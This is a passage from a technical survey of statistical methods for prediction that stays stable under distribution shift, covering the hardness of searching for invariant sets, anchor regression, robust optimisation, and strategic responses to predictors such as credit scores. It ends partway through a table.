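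Checking a given set takes only two regressions, but Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always decide this in time polynomial in the number of covariates, then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

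The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about invariance. A 3SAT problem is a list of k clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Each clause has three parts that can each be true or false, and seven of the eight combinations satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one covariate for each of the seven combinations in each clause, plus one for the whole problem, for a total of d = 7k + 1.

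In the first environment, the covariates are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and have covariance 1 with Y. Every regression coefficient is therefore 1, whichever set T one uses. T is invariant if the coefficients are also all 1 in the second environment, where the covariances encode the clauses. Two covariates conflict if they belong to the same clause, or if they give some variable opposite values. For every clause covariate in T, the regression equations then require

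5d + (number of conflicts with it in T) + (½ if T contains the extra covariate) = 5d + ½

and for the extra covariate they require

5d + ½ × (number of clause covariates in T) = 5d + ½k

The number of conflicts is a whole number, so the first equation can hold only if T contains the extra covariate and there are no conflicts. The second equation then requires T to contain exactly k clause covariates. Two from the same clause would conflict, so T must contain one for each clause, and these describe an assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives an invariant set. A fast test for invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

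Gu and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even if there is at most one solution, if each covariate is correlated with only a few others, or if the whole distribution of Y must be invariant, not just the coefficients. An approximate answer is also hard to find, unlike in ordinary sparse regression, where fast methods can predict fairly well even when they select some wrong variables.

This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because their algorithm starts from a causal graph. If the graph is right, every surgery predictor is stable, so the search only has to compare their risks. Their polynomial bound also covers only graphs with few branches, whereas NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. Their count of classes also leaves out the work of learning the graph from data, which can require exponentially many independence tests when variables have many neighbours.

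### Greedy search over surgery predictors

When some variables are hidden, the search is long even if the graph is known, because Subbaswamy and colleagues' method runs the ID algorithm on every subset. In *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) use the graph to find identified predictors directly.

For a given variable, their algorithm finds the largest group made up of that variable and some of its ancestors, all linked by hidden common causes. If the group for Y contains a mutable variable, no surgery predictor exists and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, setting the parents of the group from outside gives an identified and stable prediction. The algorithm then tries to use more information, first from the children of Y and then from variables that share a hidden cause with Y. It leaves out any whose own group contains a mutable variable.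 In the earlier example with unrecorded back injuries, aspirin use is mutable and belongs to the group for chest pain, so the algorithm does not use chest pain to predict cancer.

The algorithm greedily adds one covariate at a time from the variables it may use, always choosing the one that lowers the training error most. The procedure takes polynomial time apart from the runs of the ID algorithm, and it needs far fewer of those runs than checking every subset would.

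The algorithm finds at least one surgery predictor whenever one exists, but it may not find the best, because a greedy search can miss covariates that are useful only in combination. Suppose genes influence the blood marker so strongly that the marker is almost useless without the genetic score. Neither covariate would then lower the error much by itself, and the search could miss both. Lee and colleagues do not establish how far the algorithm's predictor can be from the best one.

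In tests on a simulated graph with 32 recorded variables, the greedy search found a predictor within the first 100 seconds and the exhaustive search did not. On data from a patient-monitoring model with 28 recorded variables, the greedy search reached an F1 score of 0.83 within a 120-second limit, and the exhaustive search reached 0.57. Both scored 0.80 on a protein network with 11 variables. The greedy search's advantage on the larger graph comes from the time limit, because an exhaustive search that could finish would consider more predictors.

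Lee and colleagues also choose by training error, so their search has the same weakness as the slower one in the example with scans.

### Faster invariance tests

Invariant causal prediction also tests every subset. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, reduce the number of tests by using prediction errors as well. Among all sets that contain no descendants of Y, none predicts Y better than the parents of Y. Their fast method uses this in two stages:

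1. Start with all covariates. While the set fails the invariance test, remove one or two covariates, choosing those whose removal makes Y depend least on the environment.
2. Once the set passes, remove covariates one at a time as long as it still passes. If several removals are possible, choose the one that leaves the smallest error.

In the first lung example, the side effect depends only on the dose. If the hospitals differ in both exposure and dosing, and the tests are perfect, stage 1 removes the dose and the side effect, leaving {X_1, X_2, X_3}. Stage 2 then removes the genetic score, because that gives an error of 0.67, whereas removing the blood marker would give 1.00. It removes the blood marker next and ends with {X_1}, the only cause of Y. Someone who wants to predict severity should stop after stage 1, which has already found the stable blanket, with an error of 0.50.

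The number of tests grows polynomially if the number of covariates removed at once has a fixed limit. With 21 covariates, the ordinary method took about 1,794 seconds and the fast one took 0.39. But stage 1 chooses by a rule of thumb, and one wrong test can send the search in the wrong direction. Nguyen and Sabuncu say that some problems may need a higher limit, which brings the number of tests closer to that of testing every subset. They left open whether a polynomial algorithm based on invariance exists for the general problem, but Gu and colleagues' result makes one very unlikely.

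### Screening

Discarding most covariates before the search also saves time, since 10 covariates have only 1,024 subsets. Nguyen and Sabuncu did this for the slower methods in their comparison by first estimating the Markov blanket of Y. In simulations with 100 covariates and few arrows, the blanket averaged about three members, so keeping ten covariates was enough. In denser graphs it averaged 27, so methods limited to ten covariates missed many of the causes. On yeast data with 6,170 genes, even the fast method needed screening, but it could handle 100 candidates for each target gene. Of its 30 most confident predictions of a causal effect, 20 were correct, more than for the slower methods.

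Sometimes it is enough to regress Y on each covariate separately and keep those whose slope is the same in every environment. With d covariates, this takes d comparisons instead of 2^d. Gu and colleagues show that it works if the covariates in the invariant set are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, and if regressing Y on any set that includes a misleading covariate gives different coefficients in at least two environments.

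The condition about correlations is restrictive, and the lung example does not satisfy it. The blood marker belongs to the stable blanket but is correlated with exposure. A regression of severity on the marker alone has a slope of 0.50 in a hospital where exposure has variance 1, and 0.67 where it has variance 3. Testing covariates one by one would therefore discard the marker, even though its mechanism never changes. Gu and colleagues also propose a penalised regression with an adjustable amount of computation. More computation allows weaker assumptions, down to those an exhaustive search would need.

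An assumption about the form of Y's mechanism can also remove the need to check every subset. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that Y is a noisy combination of yes-or-no rules joined by "and". For example, a disease might usually occur in people who have both a certain mutation and a certain exposure. Anyone who fails one rule is then unlikely to have the disease, whatever the other rules give, so the algorithm can build the combination one rule at a time. It accepts a rule only if, among the people who fail it, the disease is equally common in every environment. It stops when this is also true of the people who satisfy all the rules so far. Under the method's assumptions, this finds the causes in polynomial time. The same approach works for rules joined by "or".

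### Replacing the search with optimisation

A subset search decides whether to include each covariate. Optimisation methods replace these yes-or-no decisions with continuous numbers, so that a computer can improve them all at once by following the slope of an objective. The methods below look for an invariant set or the causes of Y, not the surgery predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, minimise a worst-case combination of the training risks in which some environments can have negative weights. If there are two environments and no weight may be below −γ, the quantity to minimise is

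max(R_1, R_2) + γ |R_1 − R_2|

Suppose one predictor has risks of 0.40 and 0.45 in two environments, and another has a risk of 0.50 in both. With γ = 0, the first scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.50, so the first is better. With γ = 2, the first scores 0.55 and the second is better. A large γ therefore favours predictors with equal risks across environments, much as risk extrapolation does.

Negative weights can give an objective many local minima, where a gradient method might stop before finding the global minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear models, every point where their method can stop is a global minimum if the environments differ only by random amounts added to the covariates and these shifts vary enough to single out the causal model. The method then reaches the causal model in polynomial time. Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates, and the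 result allows hidden common causes. In the experiments, exhaustive methods took more than half an hour with 25 covariates.

These assumptions exclude the hard cases that Gu and colleagues constructed, but they also exclude many realistic ones. In the lung example, differences in dosing policy change a coefficient in the equation for the dose, which is not equivalent to adding a random amount to the dose.

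*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) does not require linear models. Its method gives each covariate a switch that can be partly on during training and gradually moves towards fully on or fully off. One neural network learns to predict Y from the covariates that are switched on, while an adversary tests whether the prediction is invariant. Gu and colleagues report that this performs well in practice, but training is not guaranteed to find the best setting of the switches. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, take a related approach. They add sparsity to invariant risk minimization, since most versions of it have no explicit step for selecting features.

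## When is it worth using information that can change?

Ignoring a covariate can be the safest choice when its mechanism can change in any way, as in the clinics where every policy for choosing assays was possible. But many real changes have limits. A laboratory instrument may drift and still give useful readings, and leaving those readings out of the predictor reduces accuracy to protect against changes beyond those limits.

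### A shift of limited size

Suppose Y is the severity of a disease, on a scale with mean zero and variance 1, and X is a laboratory's measurement of it:

X = Y + noise + δ

Y and the noise are independent and standard normal. The calibration error δ differs between laboratories but is never larger than c in either direction. The predictor bX has risk (1 − b)² + b² + b²δ², which is highest when δ is c or −c:

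worst-case risk = 1 − 2b + b²(2 + c²)

This is lowest at b = 1/(2 + c²). Adding a constant to the prediction would not help, because the shift can be positive or negative.

| Largest shift, c | Best b | Worst-case risk, best b | Worst-case risk, b = 1/2 | Risk if X is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
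| unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | unlimited | 1.00 |

Ordinary regression in a laboratory with no calibration error gives b = 1/2. This predictor's worst-case risk is (2 + c²)/4, so it beats ignoring X whenever c² is below 2. For any finite c, the best predictor gives X some weight.

This calculation assumes that δ is unrelated to Y. Suppose an instrument reads 1 too low for patients of above-average severity and 1 too high for the rest. The shift is still no larger than 1, but the risk of the predictor with b = 1/3 rises from 0.67 to 1.02, so ignoring X would be slightly better. Limiting the size of a shift therefore does not guarantee that this predictor will do better than ignoring X if the shift can depend on the target, as the choice of assay did.

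### Anchor regression

With many covariates, an analyst also needs to know which of them are likely to shift together. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, learn this from the differences between training environments. Let r = Y − b·X be the residual of a linear predictor and r̄_e its mean in environment e, with all variables centred so that their overall means are zero. Anchor regression then solves

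minimise over b: average of (r − r̄_e)² + γ × average of r̄_e²

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second penalises predictions that are systematically too high or too low in some environment. With γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error on the pooled data.

In a linear causal model, this objective equals a worst-case risk. Let v_e be the vector of shifts in training environment e, and v the vector of shifts in a new one. The worst case is over all v with

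vvᵀ ⪯ γ × average of v_e v_eᵀ

where ⪯ means that the right side is at least as large in every direction. The predictor is therefore safe against shifts in the same directions as those in training, up to √γ times their typical size. The shifts may act on Y or on hidden variables as well as on the covariates, but they must be independent of the noise.

Suppose two training laboratories have calibration errors of 1 and −1. The objective is then 1 − 2b + b²(2 + γ). Minimizing it with γ = 9 gives b = 1/11, which protects against shifts of up to 3. To compute the predictor, one multiplies each laboratory's mean values of X and Y by √γ, leaves the patients' deviations from those means unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression.

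Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give an example in which X causes Y and a hidden variable H influences both:

X = shift + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms are independent and standard normal, and the shift is 1 or −1 in training. The table gives the expected squared error in new environments.

| Method | Coefficient of X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
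| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| γ = 1, ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| γ → ∞, causal effect | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the size of the shift, but it beats the predictor with γ = 5 only for shifts above about 3.5. In a variant where the shift acts on H instead of X, the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression and anchor regression for every size of shift.

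The main limitation is that protection covers only shifts in directions seen in training. If the training laboratories differed only in how they calibrated one marker, no value of γ protects against a shift in another marker.

### Shifts that change the variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Suppose one training laboratory has an accurate instrument, and the other has an instrument that adds a random error with mean zero and variance 2 to each reading. The mean residual is zero in both laboratories, so the penalty is always zero and anchor regression gives b = 1/3 for every γ.

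Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use such differences too. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients, compares the risks themselves:

minimise over b: R_0(b) + γ Σ_e w_e [R_e(b) − R_0(b)]

R_0 is the smallest of the environments' risks, and the weights w_e sum to 1. With equal weights, the objective for the two laboratories is again 1 − 2b + b²(2 + γ), so γ = 9 still gives b = 1/11.

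To describe the shifts it covers, let S_e be the matrix of mean squares and mean products of all the noise and shifts in environment e. The predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of all linear predictors over new environments with

S_new ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S_0)

The theorem assumes a linear causal model with the same coefficients in every environment, and a reference environment (environment 0) where the noise is smallest in every direction. Shen and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition. With two training environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many variables there are. The newer method can protect against shifts in all directions if every variable varies more in one environment than in the other.

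### Weaker assumptions about the model

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, do without the causal model and the reference environment. Their method needs two training environments and finite variances, and it minimises

½ [R_1(b) + R_2(b)] + ½ γ D(b)

To define D, let G be the difference between the two environments' matrices of mean squares and mean products of the covariates. Let b* be a point where the difference R_1(b) − R_2(b) is flat, and let |G| be G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. Then

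D(b) = (b − b*)ᵀ |G| (b − b*)

The objective is a worst-case risk over every distribution whose mean squares and products stay within a bound. The bound is the training average plus γ/2 times a matrix built from the differences between the environments. For the two laboratories, D(b) = 2b² and b = 1/(3 + γ), so b = 1/11 when γ = 8. The scale of γ differs from before because γ = 0 now gives ordinary regression on the pooled data.

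With so few assumptions, a large γ can lead to a bad predictor. Suppose X is a drug dose that equals severity plus noise in one hospital and pure noise in the other, with both noise variances equal to 1. Then b* = 1, and the predictor's coefficient is (1 + γ)/(3 + γ), which approaches 1 as γ grows. At b = 1 the risks in the two hospitals are 1 and 2, while ignoring the dose gives a risk of 1 in both. The second hospital's risk exceeds the worst-case guarantee of 1.5 at b = 1 because that hospital lies outside the set of distributions that the guarantee covers. An analyst should therefore check that this set includes both training environments.

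Gu and colleagues penalise each covariate separately:

minimise over b: average training risk + γ Σ_j w_j |b_j|

The weight w_j is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when X_j is included, so a covariate with a stable relation to Y gets a small penalty. The penalty γw_j|b_j| is also the most that squared error could increase if the covariance between X_j and Y changed by up to γw_j/2 while the covariates' variances and covariances stayed the same. A large enough γ sets the coefficients of unstable covariates to exactly zero.

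The motivating example is a classifier that distinguishes cows, usually photographed on grass, from camels, usually photographed on sand. Ignoring the background is best if new photographs reverse this pattern completely, but it can lose accuracy wherever the pattern holds for more than half the animals. A moderate γ lets the classifier use some of the information in the background.

### Protection without causal structure

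Distributionally robust optimisation usually minimises the largest risk over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. It requires neither a causal graph nor data from several environments, but the distance does not depend on which mechanisms are likely to change.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that if every covariate can have extra measurement error of the same size, the worst-case risk is the training risk plus a multiple of Σ_j b_j², the ridge regression penalty. This penalty shrinks the coefficients of both stable and mutable covariates.

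Suppose two laboratories measure the same patients. The first has a reliable instrument and measures X_1 = Y + noise. The second has an instrument that may drift by δ, so it measures X_2 = Y + noise + δ. All noise variances are 1, and δ² can be as large as 3.

| Predictor | Weight on X_1 | Weight on X_2 | Risk, δ² = 0 | Risk, δ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
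| Guards against shifts in X_2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Guards against equal shifts in both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ignores X_2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A predictor that guards against equal shifts in both measurements does no better than one that ignores X_2, and does worse if X_2 shifts, because it unnecessarily guards against drift in the reliable instrument that measures X_1. If we know which instrument may drift, we can do better than ignoring X_2, whether or not X_2 shifts.

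A variant called group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the largest risk among the training environments. It uses the differences between those environments but has no parameter for guarding against larger shifts. For the two laboratories whose random errors have variances 0 and 2, it gives b = 1/4, which is the best choice if the error variance never exceeds 2.

### Minimising a quantile of the risk

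Instead of fixing a largest shift, one can ask for good performance in most environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat training and future environments as random draws from the same distribution. They look for the predictor f and the smallest number t such that

P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

where the probability is over environments. With α = 0.9, for example, the risk is at most t in 90% of environments. With α = 1, this is in effect the worst-case criterion again.

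In the laboratory example, the risk always increases with the size of the calibration error δ, so minimising the α-quantile of the risk means minimising the risk at the α-quantile of |δ|. The results below assume that δ is standard normal across laboratories.

| α | Largest shift guarded against | Best b | Risk not exceeded in a share α of laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
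| 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 2.58 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 1.00 |

Going from 90% to 99% of laboratories raises the guaranteed risk by 0.09, and covering every laboratory makes the measurement useless.

The method must estimate the quantile from the training environments. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the distribution of the training risks, which allows for risks somewhat above the largest one observed. As α approaches 1, the goal becomes a predictor with equal risk in every environment. In a linear model, the method then recovers the causal predictor under further conditions, including that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.

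In a test with 243 wildlife cameras for training and 48 new ones, the 90% quantile of the risk was 1.81 with α = 0.9 and 2.73 with ordinary training. Few medical studies have so many environments. With ten hospitals, the 99% quantile depends mostly on the smoothing method. The approach also gives no guarantee if future hospitals differ from the training ones in a new way, because they then don't come from the same distribution.

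### Choosing the strength of the shift

All these methods require the analyst to decide how large a shift to prepare for. The next table shows the risk in the laboratory example when the actual shift differs from the assumed limit.

| Assumed limit, c | b | Actual shift 0 | Actual shift 1 | Actual shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
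| unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the limit too low can increase the risk far more than setting it too high. If the limit is too high, the risk stays below 1, the risk of ignoring X, whereas a limit that is too low lets the risk grow with the square of the actual shift, without an upper bound. A predictor designed for shifts up to c still beats ignoring X when the actual shift δ exceeds c, as long as δ² is below 2 + 2c². With c = 1, this means shifts smaller than 2.

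One way to choose γ is to use knowledge of the setting, such as a manufacturer's limits on calibration error. Shen and colleagues say that without data from the new environment the user has to rely on such expertise. Another is to choose a quantile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if all variables, including those that describe the environments, are jointly normal, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises the 95% quantile of the risk over environments like those in training. (The number is the 95% quantile of the square of a standard normal variable.)

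Cross-validation is less reliable for this purpose, because held-out training data contain only the shifts that occurred in training. Berarducci and colleagues choose the γ with the smallest D(b) on held-out data. This criterion favours stability regardless of how much accuracy is lost, so it tends to select a large γ unless b* is hard to estimate. In two of their simulations it selected γ = 30, the largest value they tried.

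Shen and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, then tested the predictors on cells in which experimenters had altered a gene outside these ten. In the 50 test environments where ordinary regression did worst, the largest error fell as protection increased (higher γ), then levelled off once γ passed about 5. But choosing environments where ordinary regression did worst favours the alternatives to it.

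Berarducci and colleagues used the same data source and tested on all 417 environments left after training. With the full training data and γ = 1.93, ordinary regression was more accurate than their method in about 75% of them, though mostly by small amounts. With only 100 cells from each training environment, cross-validation chose γ = 0.28, and their method was more accurate in about 77%, with the largest gains in some of the hardest environments. A method like theirs can therefore be worthwhile for someone who fears rare large errors, even if it makes most predictions slightly worse.

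### Measurements from the new environment

Covariates from the new environment can show how large the shift is, even without values of Y. In the laboratory example, if δ is the same for every patient and average severity has not changed, one can find δ from the mean of X and subtract it. If δ varies randomly between patients, one cannot remove it, but the mean square of X is 2 plus the mean square of δ. A mean square of 5 therefore implies b = 1/5.

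Shen and colleagues generalise this by choosing γ and the environment weights so that the mean squares and products of the covariates match those in the new environment. A second version also uses a few values of Y. This version would suit a hospital predicting heart rates 48 hours after admission, because the hospital has covariates for every new patient but at first knows few outcomes. In the gene data, it beat a regression trained only on the new environment's data when few values of Y were available, but its advantage shrank as more became available.

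Matching the covariates can mislead if the relation between X and Y has changed. If the instrument broke and X became pure noise with variance 5, a predictor that used the mean square of X to choose b would still choose b = 1/5. Its risk would be 1.2, while ignoring X would give a risk of 1.

### Relearning how to use mutable features

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a way to detect such changes without knowing Y. The method predicts Y from an invariant subset, then uses these predictions as provisional labels to learn what a mutable feature means in the new environment. Let X_T be the covariates in the invariant subset and X_M the mutable feature. For a yes-or-no target, the method provably works with enough unlabelled data if:

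- P(Y | X_T) is the same in the new environment as in training, and the predictor estimates it correctly;
- X_T and X_M are independent given Y within the new environment;
- X_T carries some information about Y there.

Suppose half of all patients are sick, and X_T is a test that, in every hospital, is right for 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones. X_M is the patient's ward, which depends on local policy. In the training hospitals, most patients in ward A are sick. In the new hospital, 10% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones are in ward A, but the analyst doesn't know this.

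1. Give each new patient a random provisional label, "sick" with probability 0.75 after a positive test and 0.25 after a negative one.
2. Calculate how often these labels are right. For sick patients the share is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and it is the same for healthy ones. This calculation needs only the known probabilities given X_T.
3. Count the provisional labels in ward A. The share labelled "sick" is 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40.
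4. Correct this share for the errors in the labels.
5. Combine the corrected probability with the test result.

With ε_1 and ε_0 for the accuracy of the provisional labels among sick and healthy patients, the correction is

P(Y = 1 | X_M) = [share labelled "sick" + ε_0 − 1] / (ε_0 + ε_1 − 1)

For ward A this gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.1, the true share of sick patients. The final step multiplies odds:

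odds given both = (odds given X_T) × (odds given X_M) / (odds before either)

A positive test gives odds of 3. In ward A, the combined odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a probability of 0.25. In ward B, they are 3 × 9 = 27, or a probability of 0.96. Accuracy rises from 75% with the test alone to 90%. In a simulation with these probabilities, the adapted predictor reached 89%, compared with 75% for its invariant part alone. An ordinarily trained predictor reached 10% because it kept using the mutable feature the way it had learned to from the training data.

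The provisional labels are wrong for more than a third of the patients, but the correction works because the errors are unrelated to the ward, given whether a patient is sick. A weaker test would also work in principle, but would need more patients. The paper gives the efficiency relative to true labels as ε_0 + ε_1 − 1, which is 0.25 here.

Without the independence condition, unlabelled data may not be enough. Suppose X_T and X_M are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one hospital, Y = 1 exactly when both are 1. In another, Y = 1 exactly when X_T = 1 and X_M = 0. The distribution of the covariates and the distribution of Y given X_T are the same in both hospitals, but when X_T = 1, the same value of X_M gives opposite values of Y. No method that uses only these two distributions can tell the hospitals apart.

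In practice, the method may tolerate some violations. In a second simulation, X_T influenced X_M directly, which breaks the condition, but accuracy still rose from 75% to 89%. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose from 71% to 88%, close to the 90% of a model trained with labels from the test environment. The same calculation can add a feature that was missing from the training data. For example, a predictor of diabetes based on age and genes could learn to use glucose levels from unlabelled patients.

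The method cannot help in the clinics with two assays, because the only invariant subset there is empty and so gives no informative predictions for making provisional labels.

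## What should a model rely on when people react to its predictions?

In the examples so far, clinics and instruments changed for reasons unrelated to the predictor. But a prediction may determine who gets a loan or what someone pays for insurance, which gives people a reason to change their covariates. The predictor then causes the shift, and different predictors can cause different shifts.

In the US, for example, a credit score predicts whether someone will repay, partly from the history of their card accounts. These include accounts on which they are only an authorised user, allowed to use the card but not liable for the debt. In 2007, companies began to sell this status. For a fee, a stranger with an old, well-kept account adds the customer as an authorised user in name only, and the account's history then appears in the customer's credit record. This raises the customer's score without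 making them more likely to repay.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, added a simulated account with a long, spotless history to 232,467 real credit records to estimate how much someone could gain from such an account. More than a quarter of borrowers with subprime scores moved up to near-prime, and over a third of those with near-prime scores moved up to prime.

Ignoring all authorised-user accounts would stop this and barely reduce overall accuracy. When Avery and colleagues refitted their scoring model without them, a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad ones fell from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was larger for people with few accounts of their own. Federal rules also require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and lenders cannot tell from credit records which authorised users are spouses. The VantageScore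 model ignores all authorised-user accounts anyway. According to Kühne and colleagues, the company behind the FICO score planned to do the same, but after warnings that this might break the rules, it only reduced the accounts' weight.

### The prediction-intervention game

Kühne and colleagues describe such situations as a game between a leader, who makes the predictor, and a follower, who reacts to it:

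1. The leader commits to a predictor f.
2. The follower examines f and chooses the environment e in ℰ that gives the highest value of their own utility, V_e(f).
3. The leader's loss is the risk R_e(f) in that environment.

Let ℰ*(f) contain the environments that the follower likes best, since there may be ties. The leader's problem is to

minimise over f: max over e in ℰ*(f) of R_e(f)

The follower can change the mechanisms of the mutable variables but not the mechanism of Y, though they can still influence Y through its causes. For example, a driver who installs safety features lowers both the predicted and the true probability of an insurance claim, whereas choosing a different car colour may lower only the prediction.

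A single follower can represent a whole population, because if each person chooses their covariates after looking at their other characteristics, their choices together form a rule that maps characteristics to covariates, and such a rule is a mechanism.

People may also base their choices on information that did not influence the covariate before, which adds arrows to the graph. The leader can still find the stable blanket from the original graph if no new arrow starts at Y, at a mutable child of Y or at a descendant of such a child. This condition is plausible when applicants make all their changes before applying, but less so when they change one covariate, watch how the system responds and then change another.

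### The case for using only causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish two kinds of reaction in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Improvement raises Y, while gaming changes the prediction but not Y. Suppose a software company prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more are improving. If good programmers tend to contribute more but contributing doesn't make them better, the extra contributions are gaming.

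If a predictor uses only the causal parents of Y, people can change its prediction only by changing a cause of Y, not by changing effects of Y or covariates that are merely correlated with Y. If Y is also a function of its parents plus independent noise, the leader's squared error equals the variance of the noise, whatever the followers do.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's reactions can even make such a predictor more accurate. Suppose a borrower repays if their monthly income plus help from their family is at least $3,000. The family gives either nothing or $1,000, and the bank cannot observe which. Some applicants who earn between $2,000 and $3,000 would repay and others would not, so the bank cannot classify them all correctly.

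Now suppose the bank announces that it will lend only to people who earn at least $3,000, and applicants are willing to raise their income by up to $1,000 to get a loan. Everyone in the uncertain group then reaches $3,000 and repays. Those who earn less than $2,000 don't raise their income, and would have defaulted even with help. The bank makes no errors, and would still make none if applicants were willing to raise their income by more. But if they will raise it by only $500, the bank turns down some people who earn between $2,000 and $2,500 and would have repaid.

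If the bank also used a covariate that only indicates family help, such as education, some applicants might change that covariate instead, get the loan and default. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best linear classifier put less weight on such a covariate as applicants became willing to make larger changes, and eventually put none on it.

The perfect result holds only if everyone in the uncertain group could become certain to repay with enough effort. When the hidden variable matters at every income, Góis and colleagues prove only that the causal predictor's loss has an upper bound, while the loss of a predictor that uses all the covariates may have no upper bound.

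A strict rule can be worse for applicants in the short run because it approves fewer of them. Góis and colleagues find that applicants can still gain overall if a loan they cannot repay would harm them enough, for example by making them lose their home.

Using only causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for encouraging improvement. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The predictor uses only Z, but people still raise X if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone. In the hiring example, X could be training and Z a portfolio of work, which is easier to put together during a course. Whether people improve therefore depends on how hard the changes are for them as well as on the causal graph.

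The recorded covariate must also be the real cause. Kühne and colleagues cite research on car insurers that monitor drivers for a limited time to set premiums. Drivers behaved differently while the insurer was watching, and the predictions got worse.

### Why the stable blanket is at least as good

By Lemma 2, predicting from the stable blanket has no higher risk than predicting from the parents in any fixed environment. But followers may choose different environments for the two predictors, so this comparison may not hold when people react to predictions.

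Theorem 3 of Kühne and colleagues covers two types of follower:

- An adversary, who wants the leader's risk to be as high as possible: V_e(f) = R_e(f).
- A follower who wants a high or a low prediction, at a cost: V_e(f) = E_e[α + βf(X) − c_e(X)].

In the second formula, β is positive for someone who wants a high prediction, such as a loan applicant, and negative for someone who wants a low one, such as a driver buying insurance. The cost c_e(X), for example the fee for joining a stranger's account, must not depend on f. For both types,

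max over e in ℰ*(f_SB) of R_e(f_SB) ≤ max over e in ℰ*(f_PA) of R_e(f_PA)

where f_SB uses the stable blanket and f_PA the causal parents.

For an adversary this follows at once from Lemma 2. For the second type, the proof uses the fact that both predictors are conditional means of Y given an invariant subset. In any environment, their average prediction therefore equals the average of Y:

E_e[f_SB(X)] = E_e[f_PA(X)] = E_e[Y]

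The follower's utility is therefore the same under both predictors, so the follower chooses the same environments, where the stable blanket's risk is no higher than the other predictor's. The equation also shows that the stable blanket keeps the main advantage of using only causes, which is that a population of followers can raise its average prediction only by raising the average of Y.

The second type of utility depends on the average prediction. A borrower who only cares whether their score passes a lender's cut-off has a different utility, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem shows that the stable blanket is at least as good a predictor for the leader as the parents, but not that it is the best one.

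The theorem also assumes that the leader knows the conditional means exactly. In simulations with a non-linear model, Kühne and colleagues found that followers could slightly raise the error of a fitted parent-based predictor by moving people to regions where it fit poorly. The stable-blanket predictor's error also rose, mostly because followers moved people to values of Y at which a stable child was less informative, but it was still lower than the parent-based predictor's error.

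### An aim that reverses the order

Example 9 of Kühne and colleagues shows that the leader can do better with the parents when the follower has another aim. Suppose a car insurer wants to know whether a driver has had an accident (Y = 1). Drivers can install a device (X_1 = 1) that lowers the probability of an accident from 1/2 to 1/3. The device also records any accident, so X_2 = 1 if the driver has the device and has had an accident, and X_2 = 0 otherwise.

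The only parent of Y is X_1, and the stable blanket is {X_1, X_2}. Without the device, both predictors return 1/2 and have a risk of 1/4. With the device, the parent-based predictor returns 1/3 and has a risk of 2/9, but the stable-blanket predictor uses the record and makes no errors.

| What drivers want to keep low | Predictor | Value without device | Value with device | Drivers' choice | Insurer's loss |
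|---|---|---|---|---|---|
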